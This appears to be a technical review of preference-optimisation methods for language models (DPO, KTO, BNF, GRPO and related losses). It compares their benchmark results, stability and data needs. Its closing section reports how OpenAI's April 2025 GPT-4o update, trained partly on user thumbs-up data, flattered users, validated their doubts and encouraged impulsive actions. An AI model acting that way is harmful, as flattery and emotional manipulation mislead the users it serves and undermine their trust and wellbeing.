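Results also depend on the base model and its training before the preference stage. Zephyr-SFT started at 39.0 on GSM8K and had room to improve, while Llama 3 started at 78.5, so its score could fall further. In the safety test on violent requests, KTO brought Llama 3.1 8B to 70.5 per cent without SFT but only 35.5 per cent after SFT on cybercrime data.

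**Contradictory labels.** Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on clean preferences and KTO on noisy, contradictory ones. Suppose a share $p$ of judges prefers answer A to B and the rest prefer B. The ideal DPO policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

With β at 0.1 and $p$ at 0.51, the first factor is 1.5. If the reference model wrote B twice as often as A, the ideal DPO policy still makes B more likely than A, even though only a minority prefers B. With equal weights for good and bad labels, KTO's updates always raise A relative to B. KTO's advantage is narrow, because the factor is already 58 at $p$ = 0.6. β is also meant to pull the policy towards the reference model.

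This account fits the Llama 3 results, where DPO led on chat and a single reward model chose every pair, so the labels could not contradict one another. It fits less well with the results of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024). In *DSTC*, they trained a 15-billion-parameter programming model on programs that it had written and tested itself. With ordinary selection, only 45 per cent of the programs labelled good were correct, and KTO lowered the model's HumanEval score from 72.0 to 62.8, while DPO lowered it to 70.1. Better selection raised that share to 52 per cent and also improved the rejected examples, after which KTO scored 73.8 and DPO 74.4. On most of the other benchmarks, the two methods stayed within 2 points under both kinds of selection. The noise here consisted of wrong labels rather than disagreements. KTO trains the model towards a wrong program if it is labelled good, whereas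 DPO can still teach the model something useful if the rejected program is worse.

In the KTO paper, GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on about two thirds of the individual comparisons, and KTO's lead over DPO was twice as large with the human judges. The judge's instructions can also change scores. Karouzos and colleagues trained a model with DPO on engineering questions and tested it on cooking questions. Its win rate fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent when they told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the subject. They did not repeat this check with KTO.

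**Answer length.** On Arena-Hard, Llama's answers were 21 per cent longer after DPO than after BNF. DPO led BNF by 10.1 points in raw win rate and by 5.6 points after correction for length. DPO's lead over KTO was still 15.0 points after the correction, so length does not explain it. On WildBench, DPO's answers were shorter than KTO's but scored higher.

### The pattern that remains

On chat, DPO usually matches or beats KTO when a reward model has chosen the pairs and both methods have been tuned. KTO also did worse than DPO in most of Jung and colleagues' tests, but their learning rate may have been too low for KTO. BNF compares better with DPO on chat than KTO does, but the evidence comes from one research group and three models.

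KTO tends to have little effect on a capable model's reasoning scores. In tests on Llama 3 and Mistral, it changed GSM8K scores by less than half a point. An earlier test on Zephyr, which also used chat data, was an exception, with KTO scoring 14.5 points higher than SFT. None of these experiments shows whether DPO would also have little effect at an equal KL divergence.

The choice of training data usually had a larger effect than the choice of loss. In the summarisation test, changing the training data moved KTO's win rate on news articles from 51.1 to 83.0 per cent. On any one set of data, switching between KTO and DPO changed the win rate by at most 13 percentage points.

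## Training stability and the comparison with RLHF

Comparisons of KTO and DPO disagree partly because they use different learning rates. A loss whose results are very sensitive to such settings is harder to use and to compare fairly. Developers can measure this sensitivity, along with three other kinds of instability: variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, sudden spikes in the gradient, and collapse, in which a model's answers become repetitive, very short or meaningless.

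Few papers measure variation across random seeds. In Li's repeated runs on GSM8K, scores for the same loss typically varied by about 2 points, more than many published differences between losses. The clearest case of gradient spikes is DDRO, whose original loss can penalize a bad answer without limit.

### The settings each loss needs

Every loss needs a learning rate and a batch size. The table lists the other main settings.

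| Loss | Other main settings |
|---|---|
| DPO, BCO, NPO | β |
| SimPO | β and the margin γ |
| KTO | β and the label weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ |
| DRO | τ and the design of the second network |
| RDRO | α |
| PMPO | α and β |
| BNF | None |

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affects results more than any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they give 5e-7 as DPO's default and recommend 5e-6 for KTO. They attribute the higher rate to KTO's rewards, which tend to be much smaller after the reference point is subtracted. KTO's gradient also starts with half of DPO's weight, but this should matter less with AdamW, which rescales each update.

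The best β for KTO depends on the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.05 for Llama 3 8B after SFT, 0.25 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.5 for an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B. When they trained Zephyr-SFT, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the GSM8K score by half a point, far less than raising β to 0.5 did.

BNF has no β, but its learning rate still needs tuning, because it controls how far the policy moves.

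### What β does in DPO

β has two effects in DPO. The first is to set how large a gap between log-ratios a preference implies. A 73 per cent preference implies a gap of 10 when β is 0.1 and a gap of 100 when β is 0.01. A smaller β should therefore let the policy move further from the reference model. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β makes each update weaker.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the combined effect by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 preference pairs with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The policy barely changed at β = 0.0005. The KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01.

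To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the push on the gap falls below a small value τ. This value stands for noise, a falling learning rate and limited training time (it is unrelated to DRO's τ). Setting DPO's push, βσ(−β · gap), equal to τ gives

$$\text{final gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

The table shows the result for τ = 0.0006, close to the value he estimated.

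| β | Predicted final gap |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

At β = 0.001, the push is already below τ when training starts. The measured gaps followed the shape of this curve, but its height had to be fitted separately.

The second effect also makes loss curves misleading for choosing β. Kruzhilov trained one model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, because the loss depends only on β times the gap. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

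His remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta \cdot \text{gap}}}{2}$$

The gradient weight now starts at one half for any β. The best possible policy is unchanged, and with plain gradient descent a developer can get the same updates from ordinary DPO by adjusting the learning rate. The new loss therefore makes tuning easier but won't necessarily produce a better model. With AdamW, much of the scaling problem does not appear until β is very small.

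β multiplies KTO's gradient too. An experiment that varies β at a fixed learning rate can therefore change both the target and the speed of training, whichever of the two losses it uses.

### Proximal Preference Optimization

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, so repeated training on the same pairs can inflate the log-ratios. *Proximal Preference Optimization* tries to prevent this with a clipping rule from PPO. The method saves a snapshot of the policy, takes several steps on one batch, and then saves a new snapshot. Its version of DPO, called P²O, multiplies each implied reward by $q$, the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the snapshot:

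$$q_w\,\beta\rho_w - q_l\,\beta\rho_l$$

P²O calculates this margin twice, once as written and once with each $q$ clipped to the range 0.85 to 1.15. It then puts the smaller margin into DPO's loss.

Clipping limits the change since the last snapshot but not the total change. If an answer became 15 per cent more likely between each snapshot and the next, it would be about 1.2 million times as likely after 100 snapshots. P²O therefore adds a KL penalty.

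P²O's clip is also weaker than PPO's. In PPO, $q$ multiplies a fixed reward, so clipping $q$ removes the gradient. In P²O, $q$ multiplies an implied reward that depends on the policy, so some gradient remains after clipping.

PKTO, the variant based on KTO, subtracts a baseline $z$ from the chosen answer's implied reward and subtracts the rejected answer's implied reward from $z$. It combines the two results in one loss, so it still needs pairs. The published formula subtracts the second result, which is probably a misprint for addition, since subtracting it would reward the policy for making rejected answers more likely. According to the paper, $z$ rises with the rewards of the chosen answers, which stops them from inflating the training signal. But if the two results are added with equal weights and both values of $q$ are 1, $z$ cancels and leaves DPO's margin, so the baseline can have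 only a limited effect while the two values of $q$ stay close together.

The table shows results for GPT-2 on a set of dialogue pairs. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implied reward.

| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.560 | 1.125 |
| IPO | 0.487 | 0.865 |
| KTO | 0.527 | 2.764 |
| P²O | 0.547 | 0.871 |
| PKTO | 0.593 | 0.409 |

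PKTO had the highest accuracy and drifted least. Across three models and three datasets, it beat DPO in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other. P²O won six, tied one and lost two.

These tests were very small, with models of at most 1 billion parameters and only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per run. With so few test pairs, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 5 points. The paper did not compare the quality of the models' answers. All methods used a learning rate of 2e-5. This is four times the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO at 8 billion parameters, and they advise lower rates for smaller models. KTO's large drift may therefore come from the learning rate.

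P²O can also collapse. Three steps per snapshot worked best, but five pushed the KL divergence above 60. Removing the clip had a similar effect, although plain DPO reached a divergence of only 1.1 without a clip. Much of the instability that the clip prevents therefore seems to come from P²O multiplying rewards by $q$.

### Separating the differences from RLHF

Unlike DPO and KTO, RLHF uses a learned reward model and trains on new answers from the current policy. Comparisons often fail to separate these two differences. RLHF uses preference pairs only to train the reward model. In the final stage, PPO uses a separate score for each answer, which makes RLHF more like KTO than DPO in this respect.

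| Method | Source of the judgement | Source of the answers | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in RLHF | Learned reward model | Current policy | One answer with a learned value function |
| Offline PPO | Labels of +1 and −1 | Fixed dataset | One answer with a learned value function |
| GRPO | Reward model or checker | Current policy | One answer with its group's average |
| Online DPO | Reward model or checker | Current policy | Two answers |
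| DPO | Labels in the dataset | Fixed dataset | Two answers |
| KTO | Labels in the dataset | Fixed dataset | One answer with a shared reference point |

The offline PPO of Ethayarajh and colleagues used neither a reward model nor newly sampled answers. It matched DPO on models of up to 13 billion parameters but fell well behind at 30 billion. The results at 12 and 13 billion are the most informative, because DPO barely improved on SFT in models of up to 7 billion.

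Offline PPO needed several changes to train reliably. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared each token's probability with its probability under a fixed reference model throughout training, so they let the ratio range from 0.25 to 4 before clipping, where PPO usually allows about 0.8 to 1.2. Once a bad token's probability fell to a quarter of its reference value, the clipped reward stopped pushing it down. They also added a KL penalty and prevented the value function's errors from changing the policy. Even with these changes, the method was sensitive to its settings.

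The experiment shows that +1 and −1 labels can be enough to match DPO at some model sizes. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not train a model with full RLHF on the same data, so the experiment does not show how either method compares with it.

### How much fresh answers help

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates the training answers receives the policy's latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model generates all the answers. Online DPO updates the generating model at every step, and semi-online DPO updates it every 5 to 100 steps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics with an automatic checker, and separately on chat with a reward model. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers.

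| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark. On MATH500, for example, it gained 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. Online DPO's additional improvement came mostly from using newer answers, since all versions used the same source of judgement. The MATH500 result also shows that newer answers can help without a learned reward model.

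With fresh answers, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less. They scored almost the same on mathematics, and each led on one chat benchmark. On mathematics, updating the answer-writing model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, with a score of 58.9, but on chat this interval was too unstable.

Online DPO trains on answers newly sampled from the model, but this did not prevent an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability on other tasks. Training on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3.

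Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included KTO. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same reward model and prompt pool in every case. In the online runs, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the policy and trained on the best and the worst. They started a new round of sampling after every 1,024 prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Fixed answers | Fresh answers | Fixed answers, humanline version |
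|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.1 | 25.2 |

Fresh answers added 5 to 10 points, whereas KTO and DPO differed by 0.7 points on fixed answers and 2.5 on fresh ones. The standard errors are probably around 1.4 points, so neither difference between the losses is clear. Much of RLHF's usual advantage over DPO or KTO may therefore come from fresh answers, and less of it from pairs.

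However, the online runs also replaced the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round. The humanline results suggest that this matters, because the humanline versions performed as well as online training while using only the fixed answers, and most of their improvement came from replacing the reference model at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in their chat experiments, so their results are stronger evidence that fresh answers themselves help.

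The quality of the fixed answers also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B, offline DPO scored 48.6 with answers from Llama 3 8B and 56.6 with answers from Gemma 2 9B, while online DPO scored 66.5. The humanline version matched online DPO with the Gemma answers, at 67.5, but scored only 56.3 with the Llama answers.

Even Liu and colleagues' online KTO relied on comparisons, because they first chose the best and worst answers to each prompt and then split each pair into a good record and a bad one. This worked better than labelling answers by fixed score thresholds, which fits the earlier argument that a single threshold does not suit both hard and easy prompts.

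### GRPO's group baseline

GRPO gives each answer its own reward, but its baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. If a model writes four solutions to a problem and only the first is correct, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for the correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. Many versions of GRPO then divide by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

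The average adjusts for difficulty. On an easy problem with three correct solutions and one wrong one, each correct solution gets only +0.25, while the wrong one gets −0.75. DRO's second network makes a similar adjustment for datasets with one answer per prompt, but it has to predict the baseline from other prompts. GRPO can measure the baseline directly, but it has to generate more answers.

The average reward is noisy when the group of answers is small. Lanchantin and colleagues got MATH500 scores of 55.7, 58.1 and 57.6 with groups of 4, 8 and 12 answers. When all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt contributes no reward signal. Online DPO skips the same prompts because it cannot pair a correct answer with a wrong one.

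With a group of two, GRPO becomes a form of pairwise training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between their scores. Liu and colleagues used groups of two in their chat experiments, so those results do not show GRPO at its strongest.

### Collapse in online training

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO diverge suddenly, even when it trained on fresh answers. They reduced the problem by increasing epsilon, a small constant that the Adam optimizer adds when it rescales updates. If epsilon is too small, Adam can take full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero and consists mostly of noise.

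On mathematics tasks, some online DPO runs collapsed to very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed. The starting model's short solutions were correct more often than its long ones, so the policy could exploit this by shortening its answers. Regularly replacing the reference model prevented the collapse. On chat tasks, answers tended to grow longer instead, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

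The variety of token choices also fell sharply during online mathematics training with both DPO and GRPO. The measurements show no fall for offline DPO, but they cannot rule one out because the measured answers came from the starting model rather than the trained policy. Rewarding varied token choices did not reliably solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training can cause this kind of collapse. Suppose a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time. With IPO and a KL penalty of weight 1, one round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. If the reference model stays fixed, later rounds reach the same odds. If each new policy becomes the next reference model, every round multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1}$ again, and after 100 rounds they are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives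 A.

When preferences are cyclic, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the policy can instead keep oscillating. Replacing the reference model can therefore prevent one kind of collapse, as in the mathematics runs, but make another more likely, so how often developers replace it is an important setting.

### Memory and computing time

The table compares the models that each method normally keeps in memory while training the policy.

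| Method | Models besides the policy | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in RLHF | Reference, reward and value models | Writing new answers |
| GRPO | Reference and reward models (a checker can replace the reward model) | Writing several new answers per prompt |
| DPO | Reference model | Two answers per record |
| KTO | Reference model | An extra pass over mismatched answers |
| BCO, BNF | Reference model | None |
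| DRO | Reference model and baseline network | Training the baseline network |
| SimPO, ORPO | None | Two answers per record |

A frozen reference model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The policy needs more because AdamW stores two running averages for every trained parameter, which take another 64 gigabytes at four bytes each. Removing the reference model saves memory, but a value model takes up more than a reference model does because it also needs training.

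Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO without a reference model by assuming that such a model would give every answer the same probability. This version scored 47.5 on GSM8K, compared with 53.5 for standard KTO and 36.5 for ORPO. It was also more sensitive to the label weights.

KTO's mismatched answers add computing time. A backward pass, which calculates gradients, takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. For each answer, DPO needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and a forward pass through the reference model, which together take about as long as four forward passes. KTO also needs a forward pass through each model for a mismatched answer, which raises the total to about six, unless developers fix its reference point at zero.

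In timings by Liu and colleagues on four H100 GPUs, online GRPO, which generates new answers during training, took over 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The humanline version took about twice as long as offline GRPO and reached the same win rate as the online version. These timings apply when training waits for the policy to generate answers. Semi-online training lets developers do both at once, because the model generating the answers does not need the latest weights.

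When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, collecting answers 64 times less often made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. The humanline version matched online GRPO at 59.3 per cent on MATH500, but only when they replaced the reference model every 12 to 24 steps. Replacing it at every step, which had worked on chat, made the reward collapse.

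## Experiments that break up, remove or unbalance the pairs

Most comparisons of single-sample losses with DPO change the loss but train on both answers to every prompt. To measure what pairing itself contributes, researchers have to keep the loss fixed and change the data.

### Removing one answer from each pair

Mao and colleagues tested BNF by hiding either the chosen or the rejected answer in a random share of their preference pairs. The pairing ratio is the share of prompts that keep both answers. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with length-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard and the average change on the same four reasoning tests as before.

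| Pairing ratio | Answers per 100 prompts | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Average change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 33.9 | 78.5 | |
| 0% | 100 | 49.3 | 80.1 | +0.4 |
| 25% | 125 | 51.5 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 150 | 53.5 | 76.4 | −0.1 |
| 100% | 200 | 54.8 | 77.0 | −0.7 |

When trained without any pairs, BNF kept about three quarters of its improvement on Arena-Hard. It also raised the GSM8K score slightly, whereas training on all the pairs lowered it. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to less overfitting to the preference data, and therefore a smaller alignment tax.

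The second column suggests another explanation. Hiding one answer from every pair also halves the number of answers and, unless the researchers lengthened the training, roughly halves the number of steps. A model that trains less would probably gain less on chat and lose less on reasoning even if pairing had no effect. The two quantities rise together in every row, so the results can't separate their effects. If extra answers never harm chat quality, the lack of pairs explains at most the full 5.5-point drop on Arena-Hard and possibly none of it.

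Hiding answers also doesn't change what the labels mean. A reward model had scored five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. A "good" label therefore still means the answer was the best of five for its prompt, so easy and hard prompts don't have to share one threshold. Users' labels may not be relative to the prompt in this way, and Mao and colleagues call their unpaired data "merely a simulation".

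Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a similar test with KTO, keeping one answer to each UltraFeedback prompt. Compared with training on both answers, this lowered Zephyr-SFT's score from 53.5 to 50.0 on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 49.9 on BBH, but raised it from 31.2 to 37.7 on TydiQA. The average over six benchmarks was 39.7 with one answer per prompt, 39.9 with both, and 36.1 for DPO on complete pairs.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" repeats the test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, where the answers to a prompt do not depend on one another. Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72 per cent of the training data. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO on the remaining data had a win rate of 63.1 per cent, compared with 65.2 for KTO on all the data and 60.0 for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.6 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

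The effect of splitting pairs may also depend on the dataset. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compares KTO on split pairs with a similar loss whose reference point stays at zero. On each dataset, one loss clearly beat the other, but neither won overall. KTO sometimes took 60 per cent longer to train because it had to estimate its reference point.

### A test with equal numbers of answers

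A cleaner test would give the paired and unpaired models the same number of answers. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. One model would train on both answers to 30,000 of the prompts. The other would train on the good answer to half of the 60,000 prompts and the bad answer to the other half. Both would train on 30,000 good and 30,000 bad answers, for the same number of steps and with the same loss.

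Developers who can afford only a fixed number of labels face a similar choice. If the unpaired model did better, labeling an answer to a new prompt would be more useful than labeling a second answer to an old one.

The two models would still differ in the variety of their prompts. Researchers could remove that difference with a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt. A third model would train on the same 30,000 prompts as the paired model, but with two good answers to half of them and two bad answers to the rest. It would train on as many answers as the paired model, but never on both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

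Neither Mao and colleagues nor Ethayarajh and colleagues ran this comparison. Takahashi and colleagues trained RDRO on one dataset that keeps a single answer from each pair and on another that keeps both, but the datasets also differ in size and in their share of good answers.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded up to 90 per cent of the good answers before training Llama 7B with KTO. At 90 per cent, one good answer remained for every ten bad ones, so most of the bad answers had no counterpart. They set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, which gave the good answers a third more total weight than the bad ones. The model still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

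DPO was a weak baseline at this size, where it had barely improved on SFT. Although KTO beat DPO, the missing good answers may still have hurt its performance. A 4 to 3 ratio of weights worked best on this mixture of datasets, but equal weights worked best on UltraFeedback. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed every bad answer and set β to 0.01, KTO became almost the same as SFT, with averages of 29.6 and 29.7 over six benchmarks.

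Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, found that a shortage of good answers did more harm. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that starts from a fully masked answer and fills in tokens over several steps, many at a time. Because it doesn't write from left to right, an answer's log-likelihood can't be computed by adding up its token log-probabilities in order.

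Their method, ELBO-KTO, estimates a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. It hides a random number of the answer's tokens, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens, and scales the total up to the full length of the answer. It averages this estimate over several random draws. ELBO-KTO then replaces KTO's log-ratio with the policy's estimate minus the reference model's.

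The reference point is the average of these differences over the batch. When the batch has equal numbers of good and bad answers, this average is halfway between the two groups' averages, like BCO's δ. Removing the reference point lowered win rates by 5 to 9 points in three settings, which is clearer evidence that a reference point helps than the original KTO experiments gave.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ELBO-KTO beat the untrained model 65.9 per cent of the time after training on about 13,500 labelled answers, and 62.3 per cent after training on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback also raised the GSM8K score from 79.5 to 82.8 per cent. LLaDA 1.5, trained on about 350,000 pairs, won 57.2 and 60.3 per cent of the same comparisons. This does not show that single labels work better than pairs, because ELBO-KTO was tested on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, while LLaDA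 1.5's pairs came from other sources.

Jindal and colleagues then removed some of the good answers or some of the bad ones, adjusting the weights so that the two groups' total weights stayed equal. Removing good answers lowered the win rate far more than removing bad ones. They take this as a sign that good answers contribute more to alignment.

Small batches may have made the imbalance worse. They used batches of 8, and with one good answer for every ten bad ones, 47 per cent of random batches that size contain no good answer, compared with 5 per cent at Ethayarajh and colleagues' batch size of 32. Large weights on rare answers keep the total balanced but make individual updates uneven. The same problem arises when bad answers are rare, though, so batch size cannot explain why losing good answers was worse.

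### Contradictory labels

Suppose a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefers answer A to answer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the ideal DPO policy can still give B a higher probability than A if the reference model makes B likely enough relative to A. A larger β makes this more likely. When $p$ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, it happens if the reference model makes B more than 2.25 times as likely as A.

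Their theorem also covers KTO on the same pairs after splitting. A then has a good label in a share $p$ of its records and a bad label in the rest, while B has the opposite. Let $d$ be the logarithm of π(A)/π(B), and let both label weights equal λ. If A and B are the only possible answers, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{\partial d} = -\beta\lambda\,(2p-1)\,\big[\pi(B)\,s_A + \pi(A)\,s_B\big]$$

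Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are KTO's fading weights, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), for the two answers. The right side is negative whenever $p$ is above one half, so every update makes A more likely relative to B.

The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a single KTO update, not with KTO's final policy. The formula shows that the sign of the update never changes. With continued training, KTO's policy therefore keeps moving towards writing only A, more and more slowly, even if just 51 per cent of people prefer it, whereas DPO's policy stops at a finite ratio.

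Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also warn that wide use of KTO could make people's preferences more alike, because models affect the preferences of the people who use them.

The result depends on equal label weights. If $\lambda_D$ is 1.5, $\lambda_U$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.55, KTO pushes both answers up, but it pushes A three times as strongly as B. If both answers are still near the reference point, training settles with A about three times as likely as B, so the model still sometimes gives the minority's answer.

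The theorem also assumes that every vote for A is a vote against B, which is true of split pairs but not of users' labels. If 90 per cent of users like A and 80 per cent like B, KTO with equal weights makes both more likely at the expense of other answers. Such labels don't contradict each other in the theorem's sense, and they show that most people are happy with either answer, which a pair would not record.

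### Adding unlabelled answers to a few pairs

Some developers have a small set of preference pairs and a large set of unjudged answers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, train on both. Their method, SSPO, applies the SimPO loss to the pairs and scores each answer by SimPO's length-adjusted log-likelihood. It then estimates the score distributions of chosen and rejected answers and sets the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers.

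SSPO labels an unjudged answer good if its score is above the threshold and bad if it is below. It then trains on the answer as if it were paired with one scoring exactly at the threshold, much as BCO compares each reward with δ. The labels depend on the model's own likelihoods, so early mistakes could reinforce themselves. To limit this, training starts with the pairs alone and gradually shifts weight to the unjudged answers. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unjudged answers, the pairs' share of the weight can fall to 3 per cent.

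The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 1 or 10 per cent of UltraFeedback's pairs.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO with 1 per cent of the pairs did better than every other method did with 10 per cent. On Llama, its lead over KTO at 1 per cent was only 0.4 points. MT-Bench scores hardly differed between these four methods on either model.

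Part of the gain may come from ordinary fine-tuning. The unjudged answers came from UltraChat, a conversation dataset normally used for SFT, and the DPO, SimPO and KTO runs did not include them. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, SSPO's instructions for sewing on a button follow the format of a similar UltraChat answer. Comparing SSPO with DPO plus SFT on the same 20,786 answers would show how much the inferred labels contribute.

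Lee and colleagues also tested label noise with GPT-2, which had to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest. When they flipped half of the labels on ten pairs, SSPO's accuracy was 75.7 per cent and DPO's was 57.1 per cent. Flipping half of the labels leaves almost no information in them, so SSPO must have learned the preference largely from something else, such as the unpaired examples. With 100 pairs, half of them flipped, SSPO's accuracy fell to 56.3 per cent. The test is therefore only weak evidence that SSPO can cope with wrong labels.

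### Test results for code

Programming tasks naturally give each sample its own label, because a program either passes its tests or fails. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* describes sampling eight programs for each problem and keeping at most one that passed and one that failed. Some problems yielded only passing or only failing programs, which KTO could use but DPO could not.

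For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, this left 6,422 programs from 5,018 problems. If every problem contributed at least one program, about 3,600 of them, or 72 per cent, had no pair. Discarding unpaired answers can therefore leave most of the problems in a dataset unused.

The paper also tests a version of KTO that labels each function in a program separately, by inserting the function into a correct reference program and running tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first on BigCodeBench Hard and then on LiveCodeBench.

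| Model | Untrained | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.4 / 5.2 | 5.4 / 5.6 | 6.1 / 5.2 | 6.8 / 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 10.1 / 10.0 | 11.5 / 11.2 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 12.8 / 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.8 / 12.7 | 11.5 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 12.7 | 12.8 / 13.1 |

KTO and DPO scores never differ by more than 0.7 points, which is one problem on BigCodeBench Hard. The extra unpaired programs therefore brought little visible benefit, although all three models had already been trained extensively and had little left to gain.

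Function labels helped more, raising the 3B model's average over three random seeds from 11.3 to 12.8 on BigCodeBench Hard and from 10.9 to 12.3 on LiveCodeBench. They also located real faults, since replacing the functions labelled bad with correct versions repaired 74.9 per cent of failing programs, compared with 32.9 per cent for randomly chosen functions. In this experiment, the finer label mattered more than the choice between pairs and single answers.

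The source of the labels also affected the results. When GPT-5.4 mini labelled the functions in place of the tests, it agreed with the tests 73.2 per cent of the time overall. It agreed on 94.1 per cent of failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of passing ones, so it labelled nearly half of the correct functions bad. Training on its labels lowered the BigCodeBench Hard score by about a quarter, to below that of ordinary KTO.

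Reweighting the labels also hurt performance. The 3B model's data had about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one, so the researchers raised $\lambda_U$ for whole programs from 1 to 2.5. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7 to 4.9. The paper suggests that the imbalance reflected how often a capable model succeeds, and that the new weight put too much emphasis on avoiding failures. This was a single run, but it is a reason not to correct an imbalance automatically.

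### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

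OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote new answers and several reward signals scored them, rather than with KTO or a similar loss on the thumbs data. The update added a reward signal based on that data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, but that each of the changes "may have played a part".

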